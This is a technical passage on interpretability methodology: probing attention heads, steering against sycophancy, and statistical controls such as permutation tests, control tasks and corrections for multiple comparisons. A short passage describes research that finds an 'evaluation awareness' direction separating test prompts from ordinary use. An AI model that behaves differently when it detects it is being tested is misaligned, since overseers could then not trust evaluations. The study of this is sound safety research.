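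| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the effect in Gemma is small in absolute terms. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. Steering along random directions also helped Llama, but much less.

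The benefit carried over unevenly to two other sets of questions. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, which has broad exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, which has school science questions. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about the same drop as the instruction to stay truthful produced, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

Genadi and colleagues also compared where attention went in the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The heads with accurate probes concentrated on the user's objection and the model's apologetic reply, while the others spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. The researchers conclude that the first group makes the model give too much weight to the objection, but a head that only copied information from the apology to later tokens would show the same pattern.

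### How people answer everyday questions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used head outputs to predict how people respond to a text, whereas the labels in the other studies describe the text itself. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say whether Chicago is now north or south of him. The label for each problem is the share of people who answered it correctly, based on 142 participants who each saw 55 problems.

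People got 71% right on average, and details that shouldn't matter affected their accuracy. They did better on north and south when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting. In a later set of problems, a dish stands on the table while Ali turns on the stove. When the dish was coffee, 79% of people recognised that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

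Studdiford and Lupyan chose heads by their effect on the model's answers, not by probe accuracy. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as painting to mountain, and three that changed the relation and with it the right answer, such as north to south. They then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer would shift if one head's output came from a variant instead of the original. They ranked heads as content-sensitive if changing irrelevant details had more effect, or abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation did. They used Gemma-4-12B as the main model and repeated the analysis on 14 others.

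Only then did they fit probes, one for each selected head, on its output x at the last token:

predicted human accuracy = w·x + b

The label is a number between 0 and 1, so the probe is a regression with no sigmoid. L1 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike the L2 penalty, it sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when a probe has many inputs and only 433 examples. The researchers tested the probe with a leave-one-out procedure, fitting it to 432 problems, predicting the label of the remaining one, and repeating this for every problem. Many of the problems differ by only a word or two, so the training data often included a near-copy of the held-out problem.

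The predictions from between 2 and 40 heads then went into a second regression. The score was R², the share of the variation in human accuracy that the regression explains. The question was whether the heads improve on simpler predictors, and there were four of these:

- the category of the problem and the way it is posed;
- the average frequency of its three-word sequences;
- its surprisal under GPT-2, a small older model, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability GPT-2 gives each one;
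- in some of the tests, Gemma's own preference between the two answers.

Both groups of heads improved the predictions, and the content-sensitive heads improved them more. With six or more heads and no other predictors, R² was 0.064 to 0.108 higher for the content-sensitive heads than for the abstraction-sensitive heads. Including the first three predictors reduced this difference to between 0.003 and 0.051. When the researchers also added Gemma's own answers, some of the improvements over the simpler predictors were no longer statistically significant. The type of problem and the model's final answer therefore provide much of what the heads predict about people.

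The researchers then ablated selected heads by setting their outputs to zero at every token. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the correlation between Gemma's answers and people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing the same number of random heads. On average across all 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the correlation more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that human-like answers in these models come more from matching familiar patterns than from abstract rules.

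### The controls in each study

The studies differ a good deal in the comparisons they made:

| Comparison | Beliefs in stories | Beliefs in videos | Sycophancy | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score for guessing | 50% or 25% | 50% | none | not applicable |
| Predictors computed from the text alone | no | no | no | yes |
| Probes on a second dataset | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nonlinear probes | yes | no | yes | no |
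| Steering in random directions | yes | no | yes | no steering |
| Ablation, with random heads for comparison | no | no | no | yes |

None of the four papers reports a probe trained on shuffled or random labels, given random inputs or tokens, or applied to an untrained copy of the model. The random directions are a control for the steering, not for the probes' accuracies.

### Depth, sparsity and recurrence

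The best heads are usually near the middle of the network. In Mistral-7B, they were in layers 13 to 15 of 32 for truth in a story and in layer 10 for a character's belief. The ten best truthfulness heads in the rerun on LLaMA-7B were in layers 11 to 18, and the sycophancy heads were mostly in the middle too. One likely reason is that these properties depend on words spread over a long text. In the first few layers, little of that information has been combined at the last token, and the final layers must compute the prediction of the next token.

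GridToM is the exception, with good heads all the way to the last layers. A later paper by the same group, *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It probed LLaVA-Next-Video again, this time with first-person videos, and mapped the heads in two ways. The first map kept the question fixed and compared clean videos with slightly altered ones designed to mislead the model. The second kept the video fixed and compared right and wrong answers. Heads that detected the altered videos were scattered across the layers, while heads that separated right from wrong answers were concentrated in the middle layers, with accuracy declining after that. The GridToM labels mixed differences in the video with differences in the statement, so some of its late heads may have been responding to the video.

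The number of heads on which a probe succeeds depends on the property and the type of probe. In Mistral-7B, most of the later heads carried some information about whether a statement was true in the story, but only a small group carried the character's belief. Genadi and colleagues found that nonlinear probes detected sycophancy in more of Gemma's heads than linear probes did. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern for beliefs.

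There is reasonable evidence that the same heads recur across datasets within one model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the four-way probes on ToMi, a benchmark with a very different style of story, and the heads' accuracies correlated at 0.86 with those on BigToM. The correlation could be high even if the belief heads differed, because heads in the first layers probably do badly on both datasets, and heads that carry only the truth of the statement do fairly well on both. Steering supports the claim more directly. Directions found with BigToM raised Mistral-7B's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions gave 63.3%.

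Different properties can also share heads. About a third of Gemma's 32 best sycophancy heads (about ten) were also among its 32 best truthfulness heads. Genadi and colleagues call this overlap limited, but two random sets of 32 out of 272 heads would share only about four.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used patching instead of probes and found even more sharing. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, they patched one head at a time between closely matched prompts in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 heads. One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, affected the answer depending on whether a character's belief had become out of date. A later group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer.

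The researchers then replaced the characters with photographs that no longer matched the scene, and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Across heads, effects on the belief task correlated at 0.76 with effects on the photograph task and at 0.90 with effects on the code task. Steering 22 of the heads along a direction derived from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than steering them along a direction derived from beliefs. Heads that look specialised for beliefs when mapped only with belief stories may therefore respond to any outdated record.

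Comparisons between models are harder, because individual heads in one model have no counterparts in another and only the general layout can match. Sahin and colleagues found the same two bands in Gemma-2-27B, with retrieval heads above the others. But the heads that track outdated beliefs in Qwen lie 60% to 73% of the way through the network, while the best belief probes in Mistral-7B were less than a third of the way through. The models, stories and methods all differ, and the heads that change the answer when patched are not necessarily the ones where probes are most accurate.

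## What accuracy should count as chance?

On a two-way task, a head that carries no information can score well above 50%, and sometimes well below. The probe learns from labels that may be unbalanced, researchers score it on a limited number of examples, and in a head map they compare it with a thousand others. Most of these studies still treat 50% as chance, because random guessing gets half of a two-way task right.

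### The majority baseline

Always answering "false", the more common label, is right for about 56% of the pooled TruthfulQA pairs. This score is the majority baseline. A logistic probe can reach it without using the head's output. If all the weights are zero, training sets the bias to the logarithm of the ratio of true to false answers, log(3.2/4.1) = −0.25. The probe then gives every answer a 0.44 probability of being true, so it always answers "false". Li and colleagues used 50% as chance, so a head at 56% would appear six points better than chance even if its output were noise.

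A probe's accuracy on an uninformative head also depends on how the probe fits noise. Chance patterns in the training set give each of the 128 weights a small random value, and on some examples their combined effect outweighs the bias. For an unpenalised probe with 4,734 training examples, the random part of the probe's score has a standard deviation of about 0.33. This changes the answer to "true" on 23% of examples, giving an expected accuracy of 53%. A strong penalty on the weights would bring the accuracy closer to 56%, and a smaller training set would bring it closer to 50%.

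*Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a study of brain recordings, points out that there is more than one way to guess. If a share p of the examples belongs to the larger class, always choosing that class (the majority baseline) gives an accuracy of p. Guessing at random in the same proportions as the labels gives p² + (1 − p)². The two figures are 56% and 51% for TruthfulQA, and 90% and 82% for a 90:10 split. The majority baseline is the better chance level for a probe because it is the highest accuracy achievable from the class sizes alone.

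### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Two other measures have the same chance level however unbalanced the labels are. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on each class:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of true answers labelled "true" + share of false answers labelled "false")

A probe that always answers "false" labels every false answer correctly and every true one incorrectly, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Suppose a TruthfulQA probe labels 90% of the false answers correctly but only 20% of the true ones. Its plain accuracy is 59%, which looks respectable against 50%, but its balanced accuracy is 55%.

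Balanced accuracy matters most when one class is rare. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to recognise word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the weights a model uses to score each possible next token. Some categories had as few as 20 words. If 20 words in 10,000 belong to a category, a probe that always answers "no" is 99.8% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

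AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so it doesn't need a cutoff. With m positive and n negative examples, it is

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the number of ties) / (m × n)

A probe that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. AUROC can be high even when balanced accuracy is at chance. If every true answer scores between 3 and 4 and every false one between 1 and 2, the AUROC is 1, but a cutoff of zero labels everything "true" and balanced accuracy is 0.5. This often happens when researchers move a probe to a new dataset, where all the scores may shift together. AUROC then measures whether the scores rank the examples correctly, while balanced accuracy measures whether the old cutoff still works.

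### Sampling noise

Even with balanced labels, an uninformative probe rarely scores exactly 50%. If its answers on n test examples are independent coin flips, its accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For a probe performing at chance on 200 examples, 100 in each class, accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. AUROC has a similar standard deviation, about 0.041.

A single probe tested on 200 balanced examples must exceed 56% accuracy to be significant at the 5% level, 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* takes these thresholds from the binomial distribution. Chance accuracy varies much more on small datasets. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two-way tasks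 with uninformative labels.

The binomial calculation underestimates how much accuracy varies by chance in cross-validation, where researchers test on each part of the data in turn and pool the results. The training sets overlap, so the results of different rounds are not independent. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) reports that binomial tests on such scores find significant results too often, both above and below chance.

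### The best of 1,024 heads

Suppose none of the 1,024 heads carries any information, and each probe is tested on the same 200 balanced examples. About 40 heads will exceed 56% accuracy by luck. If the heads' scores are independent, the best head will average about 61%, or 123 of the 200 correct.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false alarm below 5%, each head must pass at 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With 200 examples, that takes 128 correct answers, or 64%. The table shows how the figures change with the size of the test set:

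| Balanced test examples | Standard error (points) | Lowest passing score, one head | Expected best of 1,024 empty heads | Lowest passing score, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8.2 | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| 1,184 | 1.5 | 52% | 55% | 56% |

The first row uses the size of the validation set in the study of beliefs in videos. With a set of that size, a few isolated heads at 75% are not evidence of anything, but a broad band of them would be harder to explain by luck. The last row uses the size of the TruthfulQA validation set. Its labels are unbalanced, so a cautious threshold starts from 56% rather than 50% and comes out at about 62%. The best head, at 83.3%, is too far above this for multiple comparisons to explain, but they could explain many of the heads in the high 50s.

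A correction for multiple tests has to count the heads that researchers looked at and set aside. Zhu and colleagues corrected for ten tests, but they had picked their ten belief heads from 1,024. They should have corrected for 1,024 tests, unless they tested the ten heads on stories they hadn't used to choose them. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looked in GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether a word has already occurred in the text, and divided the significance level by 144, the number of heads in the model.

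A well-known 2009 study demonstrated what happens without a correction. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Some points in the fish's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. It correlates many components of the model's internal vectors with whether a film review is positive, and finds scattered "significant" correlations. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove them.

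The Bonferroni correction is strict, so researchers who want a list of promising heads and can tolerate a few mistakes can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives on the list.

### When heads and examples are not independent

The 61% figure assumes that the heads' scores are independent, but they are correlated because many heads carry much the same information. Correlation lowers the best score expected by chance. In the extreme case where all 32 heads in each layer gave identical answers, there would be only 32 distinct scores, and the expected best would be near 57%. The Bonferroni threshold of 64% would still limit false alarms, but it would be higher than necessary, since 32 tests need a threshold of only about 60%.

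Related examples can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 200 test examples are answers to about 29 questions, seven to each, and the probe tends to be right or wrong on a whole question at once. If the correlation between its results on two answers to the same question is 0.2, the variance of its accuracy grows by a factor of

1 + (7 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.2

The 200 examples then count as only 91 independent ones. The expected best accuracy among 1,024 empty heads rises to 67%, and the Bonferroni threshold rises to about 70%. The correlation can also be negative. If a head's output reflects only the question, the probe gives all seven answers the same label, which is right for some and wrong for the others. Its overall accuracy therefore varies less than it would if the probe guessed independently on each answer.

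Brain research has the same problem, because one person usually contributes many recordings, which form a subgroup within the data. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) warn that such subgroups occur in nearly all uses of multivariate classifiers on brain data and can bias both the accuracies and the tests based on them.

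### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates chance from the data itself, including the class sizes, the overlap between heads and the probe's tendency to overfit. For a head map it works like this:

1. Leave every head's output vectors as they are, and shuffle the labels among the examples.
2. Fit a new probe to every head with the shuffled labels, using the same split and settings as before, and score it on the held-out examples against their shuffled labels.
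3. Record the highest accuracy anywhere in the map.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with B different shuffles.
5. For a head with real accuracy T, count the shuffles whose highest accuracy was at least T. Call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Recording only the highest accuracy from each shuffled map corrects for multiple comparisons. A map contains at least one false alarm exactly when its best empty head passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. A threshold that the best empty head passes only 5% of the time therefore keeps the risk of any false alarm in the map at 5%. Each shuffle has to apply to all the heads at once, so that heads that tend to make the same mistakes also do so in the shuffled maps. The threshold is then lower than Bonferroni's when the heads overlap a lot. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* lists essentially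 the same steps for brain images.

The added 1 in the formula counts the real labelling as one of the possible orderings. If the head has no information about the labels, its real score is equally likely to take any place among the B + 1 scores, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the real score is higher than all 20 shuffled scores. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

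Leaving out the 1 can produce too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genetics papers often used b/B instead. With 20 shuffles, an intended false-alarm rate of 5% then becomes 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests, because no correction for multiple testing can remove a p-value of exactly zero. In one of their examples, researchers test 30,000 genes separately with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. By the same reasoning, about 49 of 1,024 empty heads would get a zero with 20 shuffles.

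The formula also shows why it is better to test the maximum than to test each head separately with a Bonferroni correction. Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.05/1,024 takes at least 20,479 shuffles, or about 21 million probe fits. Testing the maximum takes only 19 shuffles to reach 0.05, though a few hundred would give a more stable result.

#### Which labels to shuffle

Shuffling is fair only if the labels could have come in any of the shuffled orders when the head carries no information. Shuffling labels freely across TruthfulQA would leave some questions with only true answers and others with only false ones. Probes could then gain accuracy by recognising the question, which they can't do to the same extent with the real labels. Shuffling within each question avoids this because each question keeps the same number of true and false answers. If the data consists of matched pairs with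 opposite labels, one can toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels.

#### Why each probe needs refitting

Keeping the fitted probes and resampling only the test examples would take much less computation, but it leaves out the chance variation from fitting them. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured the difference while developing a test for whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. On simulated data with no real effect, where a correct test should give false alarms at most 5% of the time, resampling the items gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases, while permutation with refitting gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

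Refitting doesn't have to be slow. Braun used ridge regression, a linear probe trained to minimise squared error with an L2 penalty. If X holds the training vectors, y the training labels (coded as +1 and −1) and X′ the held-out vectors, the probe's scores on the held-out examples are

X′(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ y

The part of the formula in front of y doesn't depend on the labels, so a computer can calculate it once per head, and each shuffle then takes only one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model with 1,000 examples in each group would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression doesn't have this shortcut, but with 128 inputs per head, a few hundred shuffles are still practical.

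Braun's results also show that subtracting an estimated floor can overstate significance when the estimate's own variability is ignored. To correct for ordinary differences between two sets of texts, he subtracted a baseline measured on one split of the reference texts, which gave one comparison a p-value of 0.0075. When he repeated the measurement with other splits, the baseline varied more than the shuffled scores did, and allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745.

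#### Shuffling heads instead of labels

Some studies shuffle the labels of the heads, which tests whether groups of heads differ rather than what accuracy a probe would reach by chance. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared heads that retrieve information from a long text with the other heads, and shuffled the two labels 10,000 times. It shuffled only within each layer because treating neighbouring heads as independent would overstate the evidence.

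Comparing a group of heads with random groups is a much weaker test if the heads were chosen for their high scores. *The Anxiety of Influence* selected four heads, and none of 10,000 random groups of four matched their average selectivity. But there are about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so the top four would almost certainly pass this test even if all the scores were noise. The paper's Bonferroni-corrected tests are better evidence, but even they don't establish what the heads do. Further checks showed that one of the four attended strongly to all the earlier text, not specifically to repeated words.

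### Choosing a head and scoring it

A permutation test on the maximum accuracy can show that the best head beats chance, but it doesn't correct for how much selecting the best head inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose all 1,024 heads have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. The best of them will score about 80% on 200 test examples, but about 70% on new ones.

The remedy is to use three sets of examples, one to fit the probes, one to choose the head and one to score it. Only one head is scored on the third set, so its score needs no correction for 1,024 tests, and with 200 examples the threshold drops from 64% back to about 56%. If there isn't enough data for three sets, researchers can use nested cross-validation. In each round, they set aside a different part of the data, choose a head using the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. The chosen head may differ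 between rounds, so the average score describes the whole selection procedure rather than any particular head.

Li and colleagues used the same validation set to choose the best head and to score it, which probably inflated its score only modestly. With 1,184 independent examples, choosing the best head would add about four points on average even if all 1,024 heads were equally good, and much less if only a few were close to the top. With 37 examples, it could add more than 20 points.

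He and colleagues handled the problem in two ways. To find the parts of a model's output weights that mattered for a task, they chose eight using half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. In another experiment, they tried output weights from many stages of training and reported the best result as an upper bound, because they had chosen it after seeing the scores. If an accuracy map has no third set of examples, its best head's accuracy should also be called an upper bound.

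### Why probes score below chance

A probe with nothing to learn from should score about 50% on balanced data, but some score 30% or less because of how the data was divided.

Take a dataset with ten statements about India, five true and five false, and similar sets for many other countries. Suppose a head's output reveals which country a statement is about and nothing else. A random split puts eight of the Indian statements in the training set and two in the test set. If the training set happens to get five true and three false ones, the probe learns to answer "true" for India, but the two left over for testing are both false. The possible outcomes are:

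| The two test statements | Probability | What the probe learns for India | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 22% | "false" | 0% |
| Both false | 22% | "true" | 0% |
| One of each | 56% | no preference | 50% |

The average is 28%. Being about India doesn't make a statement true or false, but because equal numbers of the India statements are true and false, a surplus of true ones in the training set leaves a shortage of them in the test set, and vice versa. Yen's near-copies with opposite labels create the same problem in groups of two.

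Splitting by country removes the problem, and so does drawing the statements independently, without forcing the numbers to balance. A larger dataset helps only if it has more statements per country. With ten per country, the expected score stays at 28% regardless of the number of countries.

Testing one example at a time can produce an even lower score. With 50 true and 50 false examples, holding out a true one leaves 49 true and 50 false for training, so a classifier that always picks the more common label answers "false". It likewise answers "true" when a false example is held out. *The Same Analysis Approach* credits Kohavi with pointing out in 1995 that this classifier scores 0%. Logistic regression has a milder version of this problem. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) ran it on random data with random labels and found AUROCs consistently below 0.5.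 Holding out five examples at a time fixed the problem when a fifth of the labels were positive, because each group of five could then contain exactly one positive. It did not fix the problem when a tenth of the labels were positive.

Regression probes have this problem too. In leave-one-out testing, a probe that ignores its inputs predicts the average of the remaining labels. That average is slightly lower when the held-out label is high, so the predictions correlate with the labels at exactly −1. Studdiford and Lupyan used their leave-one-out predictions in a second regression, which can reverse the sign of that correlation, so a probe that ignores its inputs could appear to explain human accuracy in their study.

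A probe can score below chance because what its direction measures is related to the label differently in the training and test datasets, and not only because of how the data were split. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts to find a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary conversations, then applied it to other datasets. In one model, with scores averaged over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards, which means the direction did separate the two groups, but the wrong way round.

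Flipping a probe's sign whenever it scores below 0.5, so that 0.3 is reported as 0.7, raises the chance level. With 100 examples in each class, an uninformative probe would then average 0.53, so a fair comparison has to flip the null scores too.

### Random probe directions

Another way to estimate chance is to draw the probe's weights at random instead of training them. Heidari and colleagues scored the same prompts with random vectors scaled to length one. These random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models, while the constructed directions exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer.

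The average AUROC in this control has to be 0.5, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.6 is as likely to come up as the opposite direction, which has 0.4. Only the spread is informative. Here it was narrow, so the two groups of prompts were not so different that almost any direction could separate them.

On some datasets, almost any direction can score well above 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* examined a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels, and reports that random linear probes average 75% on some "easy" datasets. The average can exceed 50% only if each random probe uses whichever sign scores higher. On those datasets, a learned direction at 80% would be only five points better than the average random one.

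A trained probe usually beats random directions easily, even when it has learned something trivial. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The typical cosine between them is 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.09 for a head output with 128 entries and 0.016 for a residual stream with 4,096. Suppose true and false answers form two round clouds in a head's output space, with centres two standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centres gets 84% right. Along a typical random direction, the centres are only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and accuracy is about 54% if we choose the sign that gives the higher score.

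The same gap would appear if the labels marked long and short answers, because training a probe uses the labels to search all 128 dimensions for a useful direction, while a random direction involves no search. Random directions are a more suitable comparison when researchers find the probe's direction on separate data, as Heidari and colleagues did, because then neither direction has been fitted to the test set. For a probe trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, shuffled labels are the stricter comparison, since training on them involves the same search. When He and colleagues ran this check for their probes on Pythia models, accuracy with shuffled labels stayed below 56%.

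## What does a probe trained on random labels show?

Researchers randomise labels in two ways, which papers sometimes confuse. A label shuffle, the basis of permutation tests, checks the experiment for faults by reordering the labels across examples, which breaks every link between text and label. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. It gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can predict the labels of new texts by memorising words.

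Here is how both would relabel six statements if the control task goes by the last word:

| Statement | Used for | Real label | Label shuffle | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | training | true | false | true |
| Lima is in Japan | training | false | false | true |
| Lima is in Peru | training | true | true | false |
| Kyoto is in Peru | training | false | false | false |
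| Osaka is in Japan | testing | true | true | true |
| Osaka is in Peru | testing | false | true | false |

A probe that detects only the country gets both test statements right on the control task, because Japan was always paired with "true" in training and Peru with "false". Nothing in the training statements helps it predict the shuffled labels. To predict the real labels, it needs to detect whether the city and the country match.

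### What a label shuffle can catch

When a probe is trained on shuffled labels, its held-out accuracy should fall to chance, regardless of what information the head carries or how powerful the probe is. If accuracy stays higher, the procedure is faulty. For instance, the researcher may have scored the probe on its own training examples or used the test set to pick the best head.

Shuffling the labels reveals leakage between near-copies only if the copies keep a common label. Suppose a dataset contains five paraphrases of every text, and a random split scatters them across the training and test sets. If the researcher shuffles the labels row by row, the paraphrases get unrelated labels and accuracy falls to chance, even though the leak may have inflated the real score. To detect the leak, the researcher can give all five paraphrases of a text the same new label. Accuracy then stays above chance,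 because the probe can label a test paraphrase correctly after training on others of the same text.

Chance-level accuracy on shuffled labels doesn't show what the real probe relied on. If true answers tend to be longer than false ones, the real probe may predict truth from length alone. Shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so the control doesn't reveal this shortcut.

### Control tasks and selectivity

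Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The data had 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how often the real tags occur. "Ran" might get tag 10 and "dog" tag 15, and each word keeps its tag in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags in training, because they are arbitrary, but a probe can learn them word by word. The best possible score is the share of test words that also appear in the training data, plus whatever guessing earns on the others. Hewitt and Liang then define

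selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a large MLP added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity was used for memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the large MLP's selectivity, to 4.1. Limiting a linear probe's rank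 to ten makes it compress its input to ten numbers before choosing among the 45 tags. A true-or-false probe on a head already compresses its input to one number, so the same limit would not restrict it further.

Simple probes are not always selective. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. In the control version, the correct answer for a given word type was always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence or always the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. An MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative.

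Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The table gives part-of-speech results for ELMo's two recurrent layers and for an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's word vectors:

| Layer probed | Linear, accuracy | Linear, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

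Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity. This may be because words are easier to identify closer to the input, so a probe on layer 1 can memorise each word's usual tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a less technical account of the same work, cautions that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. In an accuracy map, an early head may similarly outscore a later one because its output identifies the words more clearly, even if the later head carries more information about the property itself.

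### A control task for a single head

A truthfulness dataset has one label per text, rather than one per word as in part-of-speech tagging, so a researcher building a control task for a head must choose a feature of the text to take the place of the word. The last word is a natural choice when the probe reads the last token. If every text ends in a full stop, the researcher can use the word before it.

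```
choose a feature that recurs across texts, such as the last word

for each of 20 repeats:
    for each value of the feature:
        draw "true" or "false" at random, in the real proportions
    give every text the label drawn for its value
    for each head:
        fit a probe with the same split and settings as before
        control[repeat, head] = held-out accuracy

selectivity[head] = map[head] - average of control[all repeats, head]
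```

The feature's values have to recur on both sides of the split. If 60% of the test texts end in a word that also ends a training text, the best possible score with balanced labels is 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80%. The question would be a bad choice of feature for TruthfulQA, because when the data is split by question, no test question appears in training and every head scores at chance on the control task. The benchmark's 38 categories would work better, since health questions and law questions can appear on both sides. Several random labelings are necessary, because a single draw can easily give 60% of the categories the same label, which raises the majority baseline.

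High control accuracy shows that the head's output identifies the last word, so a probe could memorise a label for each word. This undermines the real score only if such memorising helps on the real task. In the table of cities it doesn't, because Japan and Peru each appear equally often in true and false statements. A head could score 90% on the real labels and 95% on the control, a low selectivity of −5, and its output would still have to carry more than the country to reach that 90%.

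### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can fit its own training examples perfectly even when their labels are random, if there are few enough of them. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how likely this is. Let C(p, n) be the number of ways to label p points "true" or "false" so that a linear probe with n adjustable numbers can get them all right. A probe on a head with 128 entries has 128 weights and a bias, so n = 129.

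*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. For some labellings of the first p points, the boundary can pass exactly through the new point and still separate the others. A tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two. Every other labelling leaves the new point only one possible side and produces one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one of the n adjustable numbers, so there are C(p, n − 1) labellings of the flexible kind. This gives

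C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1, n) = 2. The share of the 2ᵖ labellings that a linear probe can fit is then the probability of getting at most n − 1 tails in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a 128-dimensional head and 258 training points, this is the probability of at most 128 tails in 257 tosses. It equals one half, because 128 or fewer tails are as likely as 129 or more.

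| Training points | Chance that a probe on 128 entries fits random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| 129 or fewer | 100% |
| 200 | over 99.9% |
| 230 | 97% |
| 258 | 50% |
| 290 | 3% |
| 350 | under 0.001% |

The drop is steep, and *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that it is especially sharp in high dimensions.

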